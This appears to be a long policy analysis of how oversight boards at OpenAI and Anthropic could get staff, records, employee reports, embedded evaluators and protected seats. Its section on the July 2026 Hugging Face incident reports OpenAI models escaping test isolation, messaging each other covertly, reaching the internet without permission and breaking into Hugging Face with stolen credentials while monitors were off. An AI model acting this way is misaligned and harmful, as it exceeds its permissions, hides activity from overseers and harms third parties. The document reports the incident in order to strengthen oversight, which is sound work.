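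In *Board 3.0* (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argue that part-time independent directors have too little information, support and motivation to judge a company's strategy. They propose giving public companies a few directors modeled on private equity partners, who sit on the boards of the companies their firm owns and have analysts to study those companies. These directors would spend much more time on the job, have their own analysts and earn most of their pay in long-term stock. Conventional directors would serve alongside them and handle matters such as compliance.

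A mission-guarding board could adopt everything in this design except the stock, which would give its best-informed directors a reason to favor an early release. It would have to pay them a salary instead, though a director who depends on that salary may hesitate to anger the colleagues who can end it. The design's main advantage is that the people who study the evidence also vote, whereas directors might not read even an excellent memo from a separate office.

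A board can combine these designs. Internal auditors could make routine checks, while a small separate office studied major releases for one or two directors who had time to use its work. Whichever design a board picks, the power to dismiss the staff matters most. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees who worked on safety and alignment. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies, they wrote that the company's handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the letter, Balesni had been discussing his work with board members and executives, and believed that senior people supported it. This is the dismissed employees' own account, and they did not work for the board, but they had already lost their jobs when they appealed to the SSC. A board's own analysts need a contract under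 which nobody can dismiss them without the committee's vote.

### Who staffs the Safety and Security Committee

The first SSC had plenty of full-time expertise but little independence. When OpenAI formed it in May 2024, its members included Altman, three other directors, the chief scientist and the executives who led alignment, preparedness, safety systems and security, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024). That September, OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee chaired by Kolter. The executives lost their seats, so the committee lost the members who knew the models from daily work. OpenAI did not announce any staff to replace that knowledge. It said the SSC had reviewed the release criteria and safety test results for its o1 model, both of which the company had produced.

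Two years later, the SSC consisted entirely of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff supporting them. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the ones it announced were for grants and general operations.

Taylor's testimony that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" suggests that this was deliberate. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. That is a reasonable answer about research, because a committee can oversee a laboratory without having its own. But he was also describing who keeps OpenAI safe, and he left out the SSC.

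The main change since then is that Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government, so he can read a safety case without help. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and said he hoped to provide "expertise and assistance". He is the closest OpenAI has to a Board 3.0 director. But he is still a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Neither his statement nor the OpenAI Foundation's announcement mentions any staff for him.

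The OpenAI Foundation still appears to have no chief executive, although it announced a search in March. It has been hiring, according to a December 2026 New York Times article quoted by Slashdot, but the posts it has advertised have purposes other than supporting the board. The closest in subject is the *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, who will find and recommend grants for outside work on testing, standards and research. Another post involves managing the partnership with the company for access to models and computing power. A general call for applicants asks for scientists, grantmakers and operators.

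OpenAI has staff who prepare material for boards. It advertised for a *Research Program Manager, Governance* to draft assessments and "decision materials" for governance bodies and to work with their chairs. The job may include "board-level oversight". The advertisement does not name the SSC, but the committee's papers probably come from this team or one like it. Even very good staff can be in an awkward position, since they work for the company the committee oversees and receive part of their pay in its equity.

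The Foundation may have more help than outsiders can see, since it could have borrowed employees under the Support and Services Agreement or engaged advisers without announcing it. The SSC has delayed models with whatever help it has. Still, the public doesn't know why it delayed them, or whether it has missed other cases because nobody told it about them. For instance, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the SSC knew of the security failures that preceded the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on the AI platform Hugging Face.

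Even less is public about staff for Anthropic's trust, the LTBT. The published accounts by the company and its outside counsel deal mainly with how trustees are chosen and what they may do, and do not appear to describe an office or analysts for the trust. The trustees choose directors and do not rule on releases, so they have different needs. One or two employees could look for candidates and help the trustees judge how well the directors they elected had overseen the company. Staff to review Anthropic's models would be more useful to those directors, whose board can act on the findings. The directors would still need to control the hiring and dismissal of these staff, since an office that answered to Anthropic's chief executive would have the same weakness as OpenAI's governance team.

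### What an office for one release would cost

Suppose the SSC wanted an office that could review one frontier release thoroughly in six weeks. Its staff would comment on the company's testing plan before the results came in, rerun only a sample of the most important tests, look for dangerous behavior that the company had not tested for, and check that earlier fixes had worked. In the last week they would write a short paper for the directors, with a recommendation and at least one alternative.

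The board's staff would need to see the test results and the raw records behind them, the incident log, and the minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, the company body that judges whether safeguards are sufficient. They would also need to run the model with and without its safeguards. They would not need to copy the model's weights or change anything on the company's systems.

Public job advertisements give a rough guide to pay. OpenAI offers $239,000 to $328,000 plus equity for the governance post, and the Foundation offers $220,000 to $300,000 for its model safety officer. For a more senior post, head of preparedness, OpenAI advertised around $550,000 plus equity, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The office's staff should hold no OpenAI equity, so in this example the technical reviewers receive considerably more in cash.

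| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the office | 1 person at $550,000 | $550,000 |
| Technical reviewers | 5 people at $450,000, covering cyberattacks, biology, alignment and monitoring, security, and the rerunning of tests | $2,250,000 |
| Analysts | 2 people at $300,000, one for incidents and one for safety cases and alternatives | $600,000 |
| Records and operations | 1 person at $220,000 | $220,000 |
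| Benefits, payroll taxes and recruiting | 30% of pay | $1,086,000 |
| Outside specialists | Short contracts for skills the office lacks | $1,000,000 |
| Computing | Running models and tests | $1,500,000 |
| Secure rooms and equipment | On or near the company's premises | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **9 people** | **$7,706,000** |

The figures for specialists, computing and premises are guesses, but doubling all three would add only $3 million. An endowment of about $193 million, roughly 0.1% of the Foundation's stake in the Group, would pay for the office permanently if it yielded 4% a year after inflation.

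The office would give the SSC far more time than its members have. If each of four directors spends 250 hours a year on the job, a plausible figure for a large American company, together they have 1,000 hours for all the committee's work. Eight reviewers working 40 hours a week for six weeks would spend 1,920 hours on a single release. OpenAI sometimes releases models in quick succession, so the office would have to give minor updates a lighter check or hire more reviewers. Adding a second team of five technical reviewers, with its own computing budget, would bring the total cost to about $12 million a year.

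Recruiting staff would be harder than paying them. The few people who can do this work have offers from AI companies, often with equity that could be worth more than the salaries in the table. The office would need people who care more about the job than about the difference in pay. It could lose a fifth of its technical capacity when one of them left.

### Duplication, friction, leaks and capture

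OpenAI already has safety teams, and five good reviewers might prevent more harm by joining them, which is why the office should sample the company's tests rather than build a rival set. But management can reorganize its own teams whenever it likes. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) says the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A board with its own staff could find out which account is right, and it would still have people able to assess catastrophic risks if the team had gone. Outside evaluators can't fully replace the office either, because they don't work for the board. Four groups are taking part in the pilot described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported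 that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

The objection that the office would cause friction with employees is harder to dismiss. Engineers who expect a board analyst to read their messages may stop putting their doubts in writing, which would leave the board knowing less than before. The office can reduce this risk by staying out of decisions about individual employees' pay and discipline, and by letting the safety teams correct factual errors in its drafts before directors see them. Kolter's testimony that the SSC met no pushback is mildly encouraging, though a committee with few staff may have made few demands that anyone wanted to resist. Even a good office will cause some conflict, because it will sometimes recommend delaying work that others have spent months on.

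Giving nine more people access to unreleased models would make leaks somewhat more likely. To reduce that risk, the office could work only on the company's premises and systems, and the company's security team could log every document the office's staff open. Executives could use that log to see what the board was investigating, so the security team could be required to get the SSC chair's permission before searching it, except in an emergency.

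The office also needs written rules on whom its staff may talk to. Korbak and colleagues denied leaking information about OpenAI's models to the press. They also said Korbak had worked with outside investigators while the company was still writing its policies on such work. Without clear rules, management could call an analyst's ordinary conversation a breach and demand her removal.

Capture would probably come through friendships and careers more than through bribes or threats. Of the five senior Foundation staff whom Inside Philanthropy profiled or named in June 2026, three had worked at OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba was one of its founders, Anna Makanju ran its global policy work, and Jeff Arnold was an early employee. Their background may help in running a new charity, but reviewers recruited the same way would be judging their friends' work. A ban on former employees would exclude many of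 the best candidates. The office could instead limit how many former employees it hires, require them to sell their shares, and bar all its reviewers from joining the company for a year after they leave. Half pay during that year would cost $225,000 for each technical reviewer who left.

These rules protect the staff from management, but not from a board that wants to avoid conflict. If the Foundation's full board, which includes Altman, set the office's budget and could dismiss its head, the people under review would have a say in both decisions. The SSC should hold those powers instead, and the head of the office should be able to put a written dissent in the committee's records without anyone's approval.

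## Direct access to information

A board's staff can review only the company-held records they can access, but some information can reach the board without the chief executive's consent. A director has a legal right to demand records, a contract can require the company to report certain events, employees can approach the board directly, and outside evaluators can send it their findings.

A security failure at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a good test of these routes, because some employees saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the worst of it.

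### What OpenAI knew before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, the models got out of their isolated systems and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model for internal use only. Not For Private Gain puts the number of agents in the attack at around 700, each a copy of a model with its own task.

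The first signs came during training. On May 12 an agent left a message for other agents, although OpenAI had not enabled them to communicate. In late May an OpenAI team noticed such messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, employees looking into suspicious activity traced it to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and repaired the service, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says that the leaders of this response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant.

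The agents began using other people's Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were inside the platform's systems the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own network on July 19, its investigators connected the two events on July 20, and the company announced its involvement on July 21.

Nobody outside OpenAI has established when the SSC learned of these events. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 24 a company spokesperson had said the committee would oversee the review of the incident, and OpenAI (2026) gave the same assurance in its public statement on the attack. Neither statement covers May or June. Either the committee knew about the early signs and made a bad judgment by letting the tests continue, or nobody told it and it had no chance to judge. The second seems more likely, because the leaders of the July response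 could hardly have briefed the committee on something they had not understood themselves.

So a board can miss a serious problem even when no executive is hiding it. A reporting channel would have helped in this case only if it had brought the facts to the board before management understood them.

| Route | What sets it off | What the board gets | How management can delay or narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
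| Legal inspection | A director's demand | Company records, usually including legal advice | Dispute the director's purpose, or claim that she has become an adversary |
| Contractual notice | An event the contract lists | A warning, often a short one | Decide that the event does not count |
| Staff report | An employee's decision to speak | What that employee knows | Send reports through managers, or make employees afraid to file them |
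| Outside evaluation | An agreement with the company | Independent findings | Limit access, vet the evaluators or redact the report |

### A director's right to inspect records

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and section 220(d) of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. She doesn't need a board vote. If the company refuses, she can sue in the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. The court can set conditions on the inspection.

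The leading case on the limits of this right is *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013). Jason Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and belonged to an investment group that owned a large part of it. The other directors approved a major refinancing after excluding him from the preparations. When he sued, the company tried to withhold its lawyers' advice from him. The court ruled for Kalisman and called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered". A company's lawyers advise the board as a whole, so the company generally can't claim confidentiality against an individual director.

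The court recognized three exceptions. First, a director may have agreed in advance to receive less information. Second, the board may openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers, whose advice directors outside the committee have no right to see. Third, the company can withhold legal advice from a director once the two are so clearly adversaries that he can no longer reasonably think the board's lawyers also work for him.

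A director investigating a safety problem should therefore ask for records early, while relations are still good. The adversary exception covers legal advice, not test results or incident logs, but the two can be hard to separate because companies often have lawyers commission the investigation of a security breach. If a director has already threatened to sue, the company may be able to withhold its best account of what went wrong as a confidential legal document.

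The same rules protect a chief executive who sits on the board. Altman was a director in November 2023, so he had a claim to the legal advice that the board's lawyers gave about removing him, at least until the conflict was open. The other directors could have avoided this by forming a special committee, but the exception requires them to do so openly, which would have alerted him to their plan. Altman now sits on the boards of both the Foundation and the Group. A permanent committee that excluded him and had its own law firm would let other directors take advice in private without announcing anything new.

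Inspection would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In June a Group director had the right to see what the team had noticed in May, but she had no reason to ask for it. Even a fast lawsuit over records usually takes weeks or months. The right to inspect is more useful as legal backing for a routine request, such as a copy of the full incident log every month. A director who reads the log regularly doesn't need to guess what might be in it, and a sudden refusal to supply it would itself be a warning.

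### Observers, stockholders and trustees

Kolter and Christiano are observers at OpenAI Group, so they have no right under section 220(d) to inspect its records. They can inspect the Foundation's records because they are directors of the Foundation. Observers have whatever rights a contract gives them. Investors' observers often have to leave the room when the directors take legal advice or discuss a conflict of interest.

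Kolter's contract rights are better than most. The restructuring agreements give him "full observation rights" at the Group's meetings, and under the California memorandum he also receives the information the Group's board gets about AI safety. But he has no independent right to information that management has not given the board. If the early signs of the Hugging Face attack never appeared in the Group's board papers, his observer rights would not have helped him find them. Christiano may have weaker rights, because the agreements give these rights to the committee's chair and the OpenAI Foundation described him only as a non-voting observer.

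The agreements keep Kolter off the Group's board to make him more independent of the business, but this also denies him a director's right to inspect the Group's records. The SSC's other members are also Group directors, so they could demand those records under section 220(d) and could probably share what they found with the committee. Delaware courts have generally let a director pass information to a stockholder that has the power to put her on the board, or to which she also owes fiduciary duties, and the Foundation meets both tests. Still, no court appears to have applied this rule to a charity overseeing an AI company, and a director would be safer with a written agreement that allows the sharing.

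The Foundation could also demand records as a stockholder, but this right is much narrower, and Delaware narrowed it further in March 2025. A stockholder must describe its purpose and the records it wants with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The amended law also limits books and records to a list that includes the charter and bylaws, minutes of board and committee meetings, materials the directors received in connection with board actions, recent financial statements and questionnaires about directors' independence. Emails and engineers' logs are not on the list. A court can order a company to hand over other specific records, but the stockholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential.

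The list has a gap for safety oversight, because the minutes and board papers will contain nothing about a problem that management never told the Group's board about. A stockholder's demand is therefore useful mainly for finding out, after an incident, what the directors knew. The attorneys general could want the SSC's minutes for the same reason, since they ought to show when the SSC first discussed the agents' behavior.

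At Anthropic the LTBT's trustees are not directors, so they too lack a right under section 220(d). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post written shortly before the company went public, the trust owns a single Class T share, which gives it the same narrow inspection right as any other stockholder. But the four directors it can elect each have a director's full inspection right. Because the trust elects them by its own vote, they have a good argument for passing what they learn to the trustees, unless an agreement forbids it. They may be reluctant, since they owe duties to Anthropic and its stockholders, and a trustee who received inside information about a listed company would have to keep it confidential.

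### Notices that a contract requires

A contract can require a company to volunteer information, so that a board doesn't need to know what to ask for. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of certain actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, and suggests that the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors. The trust could then ask those directors to oppose a deal or, in an extreme case, replace them before the vote.

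Much depends on the terms of the trust agreement and of a separate voting agreement that apparently binds the trust, neither of which was public when loops wrote in October 2026. A few days' notice would give trustees with other jobs little time to find a lawyer and agree on a response. If Anthropic's management decides whether a model is "sufficiently" capable, it can avoid giving notice by giving a low estimate of what the model can do. Both of loops's examples concern transfers, so the trustees would get no warning about a model that the company was testing on its own systems.

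A right of approval is stronger than a right to notice. Under the restructuring agreements, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written consent before it sells material assets, changes its mission or creates new stock that can vote for directors, and it can't lawfully go ahead until the Foundation has enough information to decide. The SSC also has a contractual right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security, but Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not published the contract or revealed how it defines those words.

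In practice, reviews tend to start when a company wants to release something. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released, so no release plan would have triggered a review. The SSC's formal remit also covers model development, and a notice clause could make that part of the remit more effective. The clause could require a report within 48 hours whenever a model reaches a system or network it had no permission to use, agents communicate outside approved channels, or a test runs without its normal monitoring. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests in this incident.

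An engineer can check whether any of these triggers has occurred. A clause that covered only "serious incidents" would have failed in May, because the people who saw the messages did not think they were serious. The clause should also make one named employee, such as the head of security, responsible for sending the notice directly to the committee, and allow that person to send an incomplete account and correct it later. Under such a rule, the SSC would have heard from OpenAI in late May, more than a month before the attack.

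The committee might still have done nothing, since the first notice would have described a few odd messages and some unauthorized internet access. It might also have received many similar notices. Not For Private Gain quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". Broad triggers produce false alarms, and a committee of part-time directors would need staff to sort them. But three reports in six weeks about agents getting around the same controls would have given the SSC a reason to ask why the tests were continuing.

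### Reports from employees

Employees often know about a problem before anyone has written it up. The team that noticed the agents' messages in May could have told the SSC that week if they had realized what they were seeing and known whom to call.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the safety of the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors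 at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

This gives directors information that a chief executive can't lawfully keep from them, but it has limits for a mission-guarding board. The law requires reports to go to the developer's directors and does not mention a parent charity's board or a trust that elects directors, so the SSC's observers and Anthropic's trustees would have to rely on directors to pass reports on. Quarterly reporting is also slow, since a company could receive a report in late May and lawfully wait until August to share it, by which time the Hugging Face attack was over. The employees who saw the first messages also might not have thought they had found a catastrophic risk.

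SB 53 also forbids retaliation against these employees when they report such concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The committee of a parent charity may not fit any of these descriptions. OpenAI could resolve this with a policy that lets any employee contact the SSC's chair about safety without telling a manager and forbids anyone from punishing them for it. The committee, not the company's human resources department, should run the mailbox for these reports.

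The October 2026 letter to the SSC from Korbak, Wang and Balesni shows why such a policy needs to be explicit. All three had done work that the committee would want to know about. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation, and Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. The three wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the company's unsettled rules on outside investigators. They also mentioned an allegation about the sharing of a memo meant for the board, and said nobody had ever raised it with them.

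Wang's case was different. She had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and according to the letter the company's technical staff failed to remove her access when she asked. She later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. OpenAI may see all three cases differently, and an employer can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential material. But the effect on other employees matters to the committee whether or not the dismissals were fair. Koch (2026), a supporter of AI whistleblowers, argued in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

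The three asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and to share the letter widely inside OpenAI. The SSC could go further by asking for the evidence behind any dismissal of an employee who worked on safety, interviewing the person before she leaves, and telling the remaining staff that they can still come to the committee. It would not have to decide every employment dispute to do this, and it would get an account from someone who no longer depends on management for a salary, though perhaps one with a grievance.

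### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testers have checked AI models for years, but usually shortly before release and on the developer's terms. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published about its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Testing a finished model also misses problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began during development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

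After the attack, the heads of several AI companies promised to let evaluators work in their offices with access like an employee's. Anthropic was first, announcing in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team this access. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to the French news article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that evaluators should not own equity in the company they assess, and that it wanted them to understand its systems as well as it does.

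Anthropic can still redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic told METR that it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, and list in general terms what was missing, so readers know how much they have to take on trust.

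Board members already owe the company confidentiality, so they do not need to accept the same limits as the public. Anthropic's directors could use their inspection rights to ask for METR's unredacted findings. The LTBT's trustees would have a weaker claim. It is unclear whether either group receives the findings automatically, but Anthropic could easily promise that both will.

OpenAI has made such a promise for at least one evaluator. In November 2026 it agreed to pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week review, starting in early December, of the company's own tests for deception and similar behavior. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will give the SSC its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee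 if talks with OpenAI's executives don't settle them.

This gives the SSC facts that management can't edit, but management still controls much of what the evaluators see. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions in the public report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So if a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack were among the few that Transluce can examine, the SSC would learn about it from this pilot, but the public would not. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it can report publicly which requests the company refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

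The other pilots differ in whom they mainly serve. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo plans two public reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), including failures that the company's monitors may have missed. Of the four pilots, METR's most closely matches the circumstances in which the Hugging Face incident began.

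Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may be useful to the company, but a board should not count it as independent oversight unless the board also receives the results.

Conversations with employees are a particular weakness. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve the company before any substantive discussion, NPR reported. An employee who noticed something like the messages in May, and whose manager dismissed her concern, would probably not want the company to know she was talking to Apollo.

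Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, which OpenAI undertook voluntarily, but neither he nor Transluce considers the access comparable to an employee's.

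Evaluators should be free to call the SSC's chair the day they find a problem. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give the company time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is no reason to delay telling the SSC. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear routes for escalating concerns. A six-week pilot is far from continuous, and a quarterly report would have been too slow for a problem that grew from a few messages into an attack in two months.

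Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions. The SSC has the power to give them weight. It would be in a stronger position if the Foundation hired the evaluators itself, under a multi-year contract that required the Group to admit them. Currently, management could respond to an awkward report by letting the pilot end on schedule.

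## Who appoints the guardians, and what staggered terms protect

The strength of a mission-guarding board depends partly on who appoints its directors and who can remove them, because a director can demand records or back an evaluator's unwelcome report only while she holds her seat. If investors can replace her at the next election, they only have to wait. Management can also get her removed by persuading her colleagues, if they have that power.

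### Four ways to win and lose a seat

The stockholders of an ordinary company elect its directors at the annual meeting. When there are more candidates than seats, those with the most votes win, so a challenger with 51% of the votes can take every seat at once. In Delaware a majority of stockholders can also generally remove directors between elections without giving a reason, although many listed companies make it hard for stockholders to call a special meeting.

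A parent organization that holds all the shares with the right to elect a subsidiary's directors can appoint them one day and dismiss them the next, without campaigning for votes. Outsiders can't remove these directors without first winning control of the parent, but the directors have no protection from the parent.

The boards of many charities and trusts choose their own new members. A member leaves when her term ends and her colleagues don't renew it, or when enough of them vote to remove her. No outsider has a vote, so departures can change who holds the majority. OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, which lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. In November, four of the remaining six members removed Sam Altman as CEO and from the board.

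On a staggered board, usually a third of the directors come up for election each year, for three-year terms. Unless a Delaware company's charter provides otherwise, stockholders can remove these directors early only for cause, which means serious misconduct or neglect. In *Campbell v. Loew's* (1957), a Delaware court held that wanting to take control of the company was not cause, though a deliberate campaign of harassment could be. In a 2015 case about VAALCO Energy, a court ruled that a company that elects its whole board every year can't limit removal to cause. So an ordinary Delaware company generally has to stagger its directors' terms to give them this protection.

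Suppose that a board has nine seats and a challenger wants five of them.

| How the board fills its nine seats | What the challenger needs | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholders elect all nine every year | To win one election | A year at most |
| A parent appoints and removes all nine | Control of the parent | As long as it takes to win the parent |
| The members choose their successors | The support of a majority of the members | No fixed time |
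| Stockholders elect three a year and can remove directors only for cause | To win two elections in a row | From just over one year to about two |

A challenger that wins one election to a staggered board of nine gets three seats, and a second win brings it to six. It must keep its campaign going for the year in between, while the other directors still run the company. If stockholders can enlarge the board, a challenger could avoid the wait by adding ten seats and filling them all at one meeting, which would give it ten votes out of nineteen. A company that relies on staggered terms therefore has to give its directors sole power to change the number of seats.

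Air Products, an industrial gas company, tried to buy its competitor Airgas in 2010. Airgas had nine directors with staggered terms and a poison pill, a plan to dilute the holding of anyone who bought a large block of shares without the board's consent. Air Products therefore needed the board to agree. That September, Air Products won all three seats up for election, and stockholders approved its proposal to hold the next annual meeting four months later. The Delaware Supreme Court struck down the new date because it would have cut short the other directors' terms.

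The three new directors then hired their own advisers, studied the offer and agreed with the rest of the board that $70 a share was too little. Air Products gave up in February 2011. Directors owe their duties to the company they serve, so whoever elects them, including Anthropic's trust, can't count on their votes.

### How well staggered boards work

In *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards* (2002), Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian measured how well staggered boards protected US companies from hostile bids, which are takeover offers that the target's board opposes, between 1996 and 2000. They called a staggered board "effective" if a bidder could neither dismiss the directors early nor pack the board with new ones. No bidder won control of an effective staggered board through elections. Having one raised the average target's chance of staying independent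 from 34% to 61%, and cut the first bidder's chance of success from 34% to 14%. In the remaining cases another buyer acquired the company.

Bebchuk and his colleagues estimated that effective staggered boards reduced returns for targets' stockholders by 8% to 10%, because targets that stayed independent did worse on average than if they had accepted the bid, and higher offers for other targets did not make up the difference. But the study covered only companies that had received a hostile bid, so it could not measure any benefits staggered boards had for other companies.

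Several later studies found that companies with staggered boards had a lower market value relative to their assets than companies without them. The boards may not be the cause, since a company whose share price is already low has more reason to fear a takeover and to stagger its board. *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2017), by Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe, dealt with this problem by following the same companies over time, from 1978 to 2015. It found no evidence that adopting a staggered board lowered a company's value. At companies that did a lot of research, or depended heavily on relationships with customers, employees and other partners, staggered boards were associated with higher value. The paper suggests that directors who are harder to replace can commit the company to long projects, which makes partners more willing to invest in working with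 it.

Companies still chose when to change their boards, so something else could have caused both the change and the rise in value. *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?* (2021), by Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Charles Wang, uses a better test, a 1990 Massachusetts law that imposed staggered boards on public companies incorporated there. Compared with similar companies elsewhere, these companies later invested more in research, obtained more patents and gained in value, mainly if they were already innovative.

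The first study shows that staggered terms are very good at stopping outsiders from winning a board through elections. The later ones suggest that this need not harm companies that depend on research, as AI companies do. None of the studies tested whether protected directors are more faithful to a public mission; they measured returns, investment and patents. Large US companies have increasingly moved to electing every director annually, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* points out, which makes them more responsive to stockholders on matters such as executive pay.

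### Anthropic after the listing

Anthropic's arrangements since November 2026 use all four rules, although staggered terms will take effect later. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) choose their own successors. The trust elects and removes four of the seven directors, much as a parent organization would, through its single Class T share, which Lichtenberg reports has no expiry date. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. Without that approval, the trust would have only three directors, one short of a majority.

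Stockholders elect the other three directors, but the founders decide the result. Their company, Founder LLC, holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the general vote. Class A stockholders, including the public, hold the other 49.9%, so the founders' candidates would win even if every Class A vote went against them. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the LLC's seven members can decide how it votes. If no four agree, the LLC must split its vote in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders, which in effect lets those stockholders decide.

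The Class F share lapses if fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the LLC for 90 days. Four founders could therefore leave without the share lapsing. If a majority of the remaining three could still decide the LLC's vote, two people would then control 50.1% of the general vote.

Anthropic's board becomes staggered only after the Class F share is gone. The directors will then divide into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms. Seven seats would presumably split into groups of two, two and three, so a challenger would have to win two elections to gain a majority of four. Staggering the board earlier would achieve little, because no outsider can win a seat while the founders hold their majority.

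But as long as the trust has its Class T share, the general vote will fill only three seats, so a challenger could win all three and still be in the minority. Staggered terms would decide who controls Anthropic only if the Class T share disappeared too, a possibility that the company's filing for the stock offering covers. Unless the charter made an exception for the trust, staggered terms would also stop it from replacing its own directors at will, because Delaware normally lets stockholders remove directors on a staggered board only for cause.

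Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left. The number of seats alone doesn't support the first claim, since the four directors the trust chooses can outvote the three the founders choose. But Mowshowitz is also considering the founders' ability to override the trust with the support of employees, who hold Class E shares. His second claim is sounder, though he doubts the trust would help much with AI safety because he sees it as a body suited to good corporate governance.

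### One-year terms for trustees

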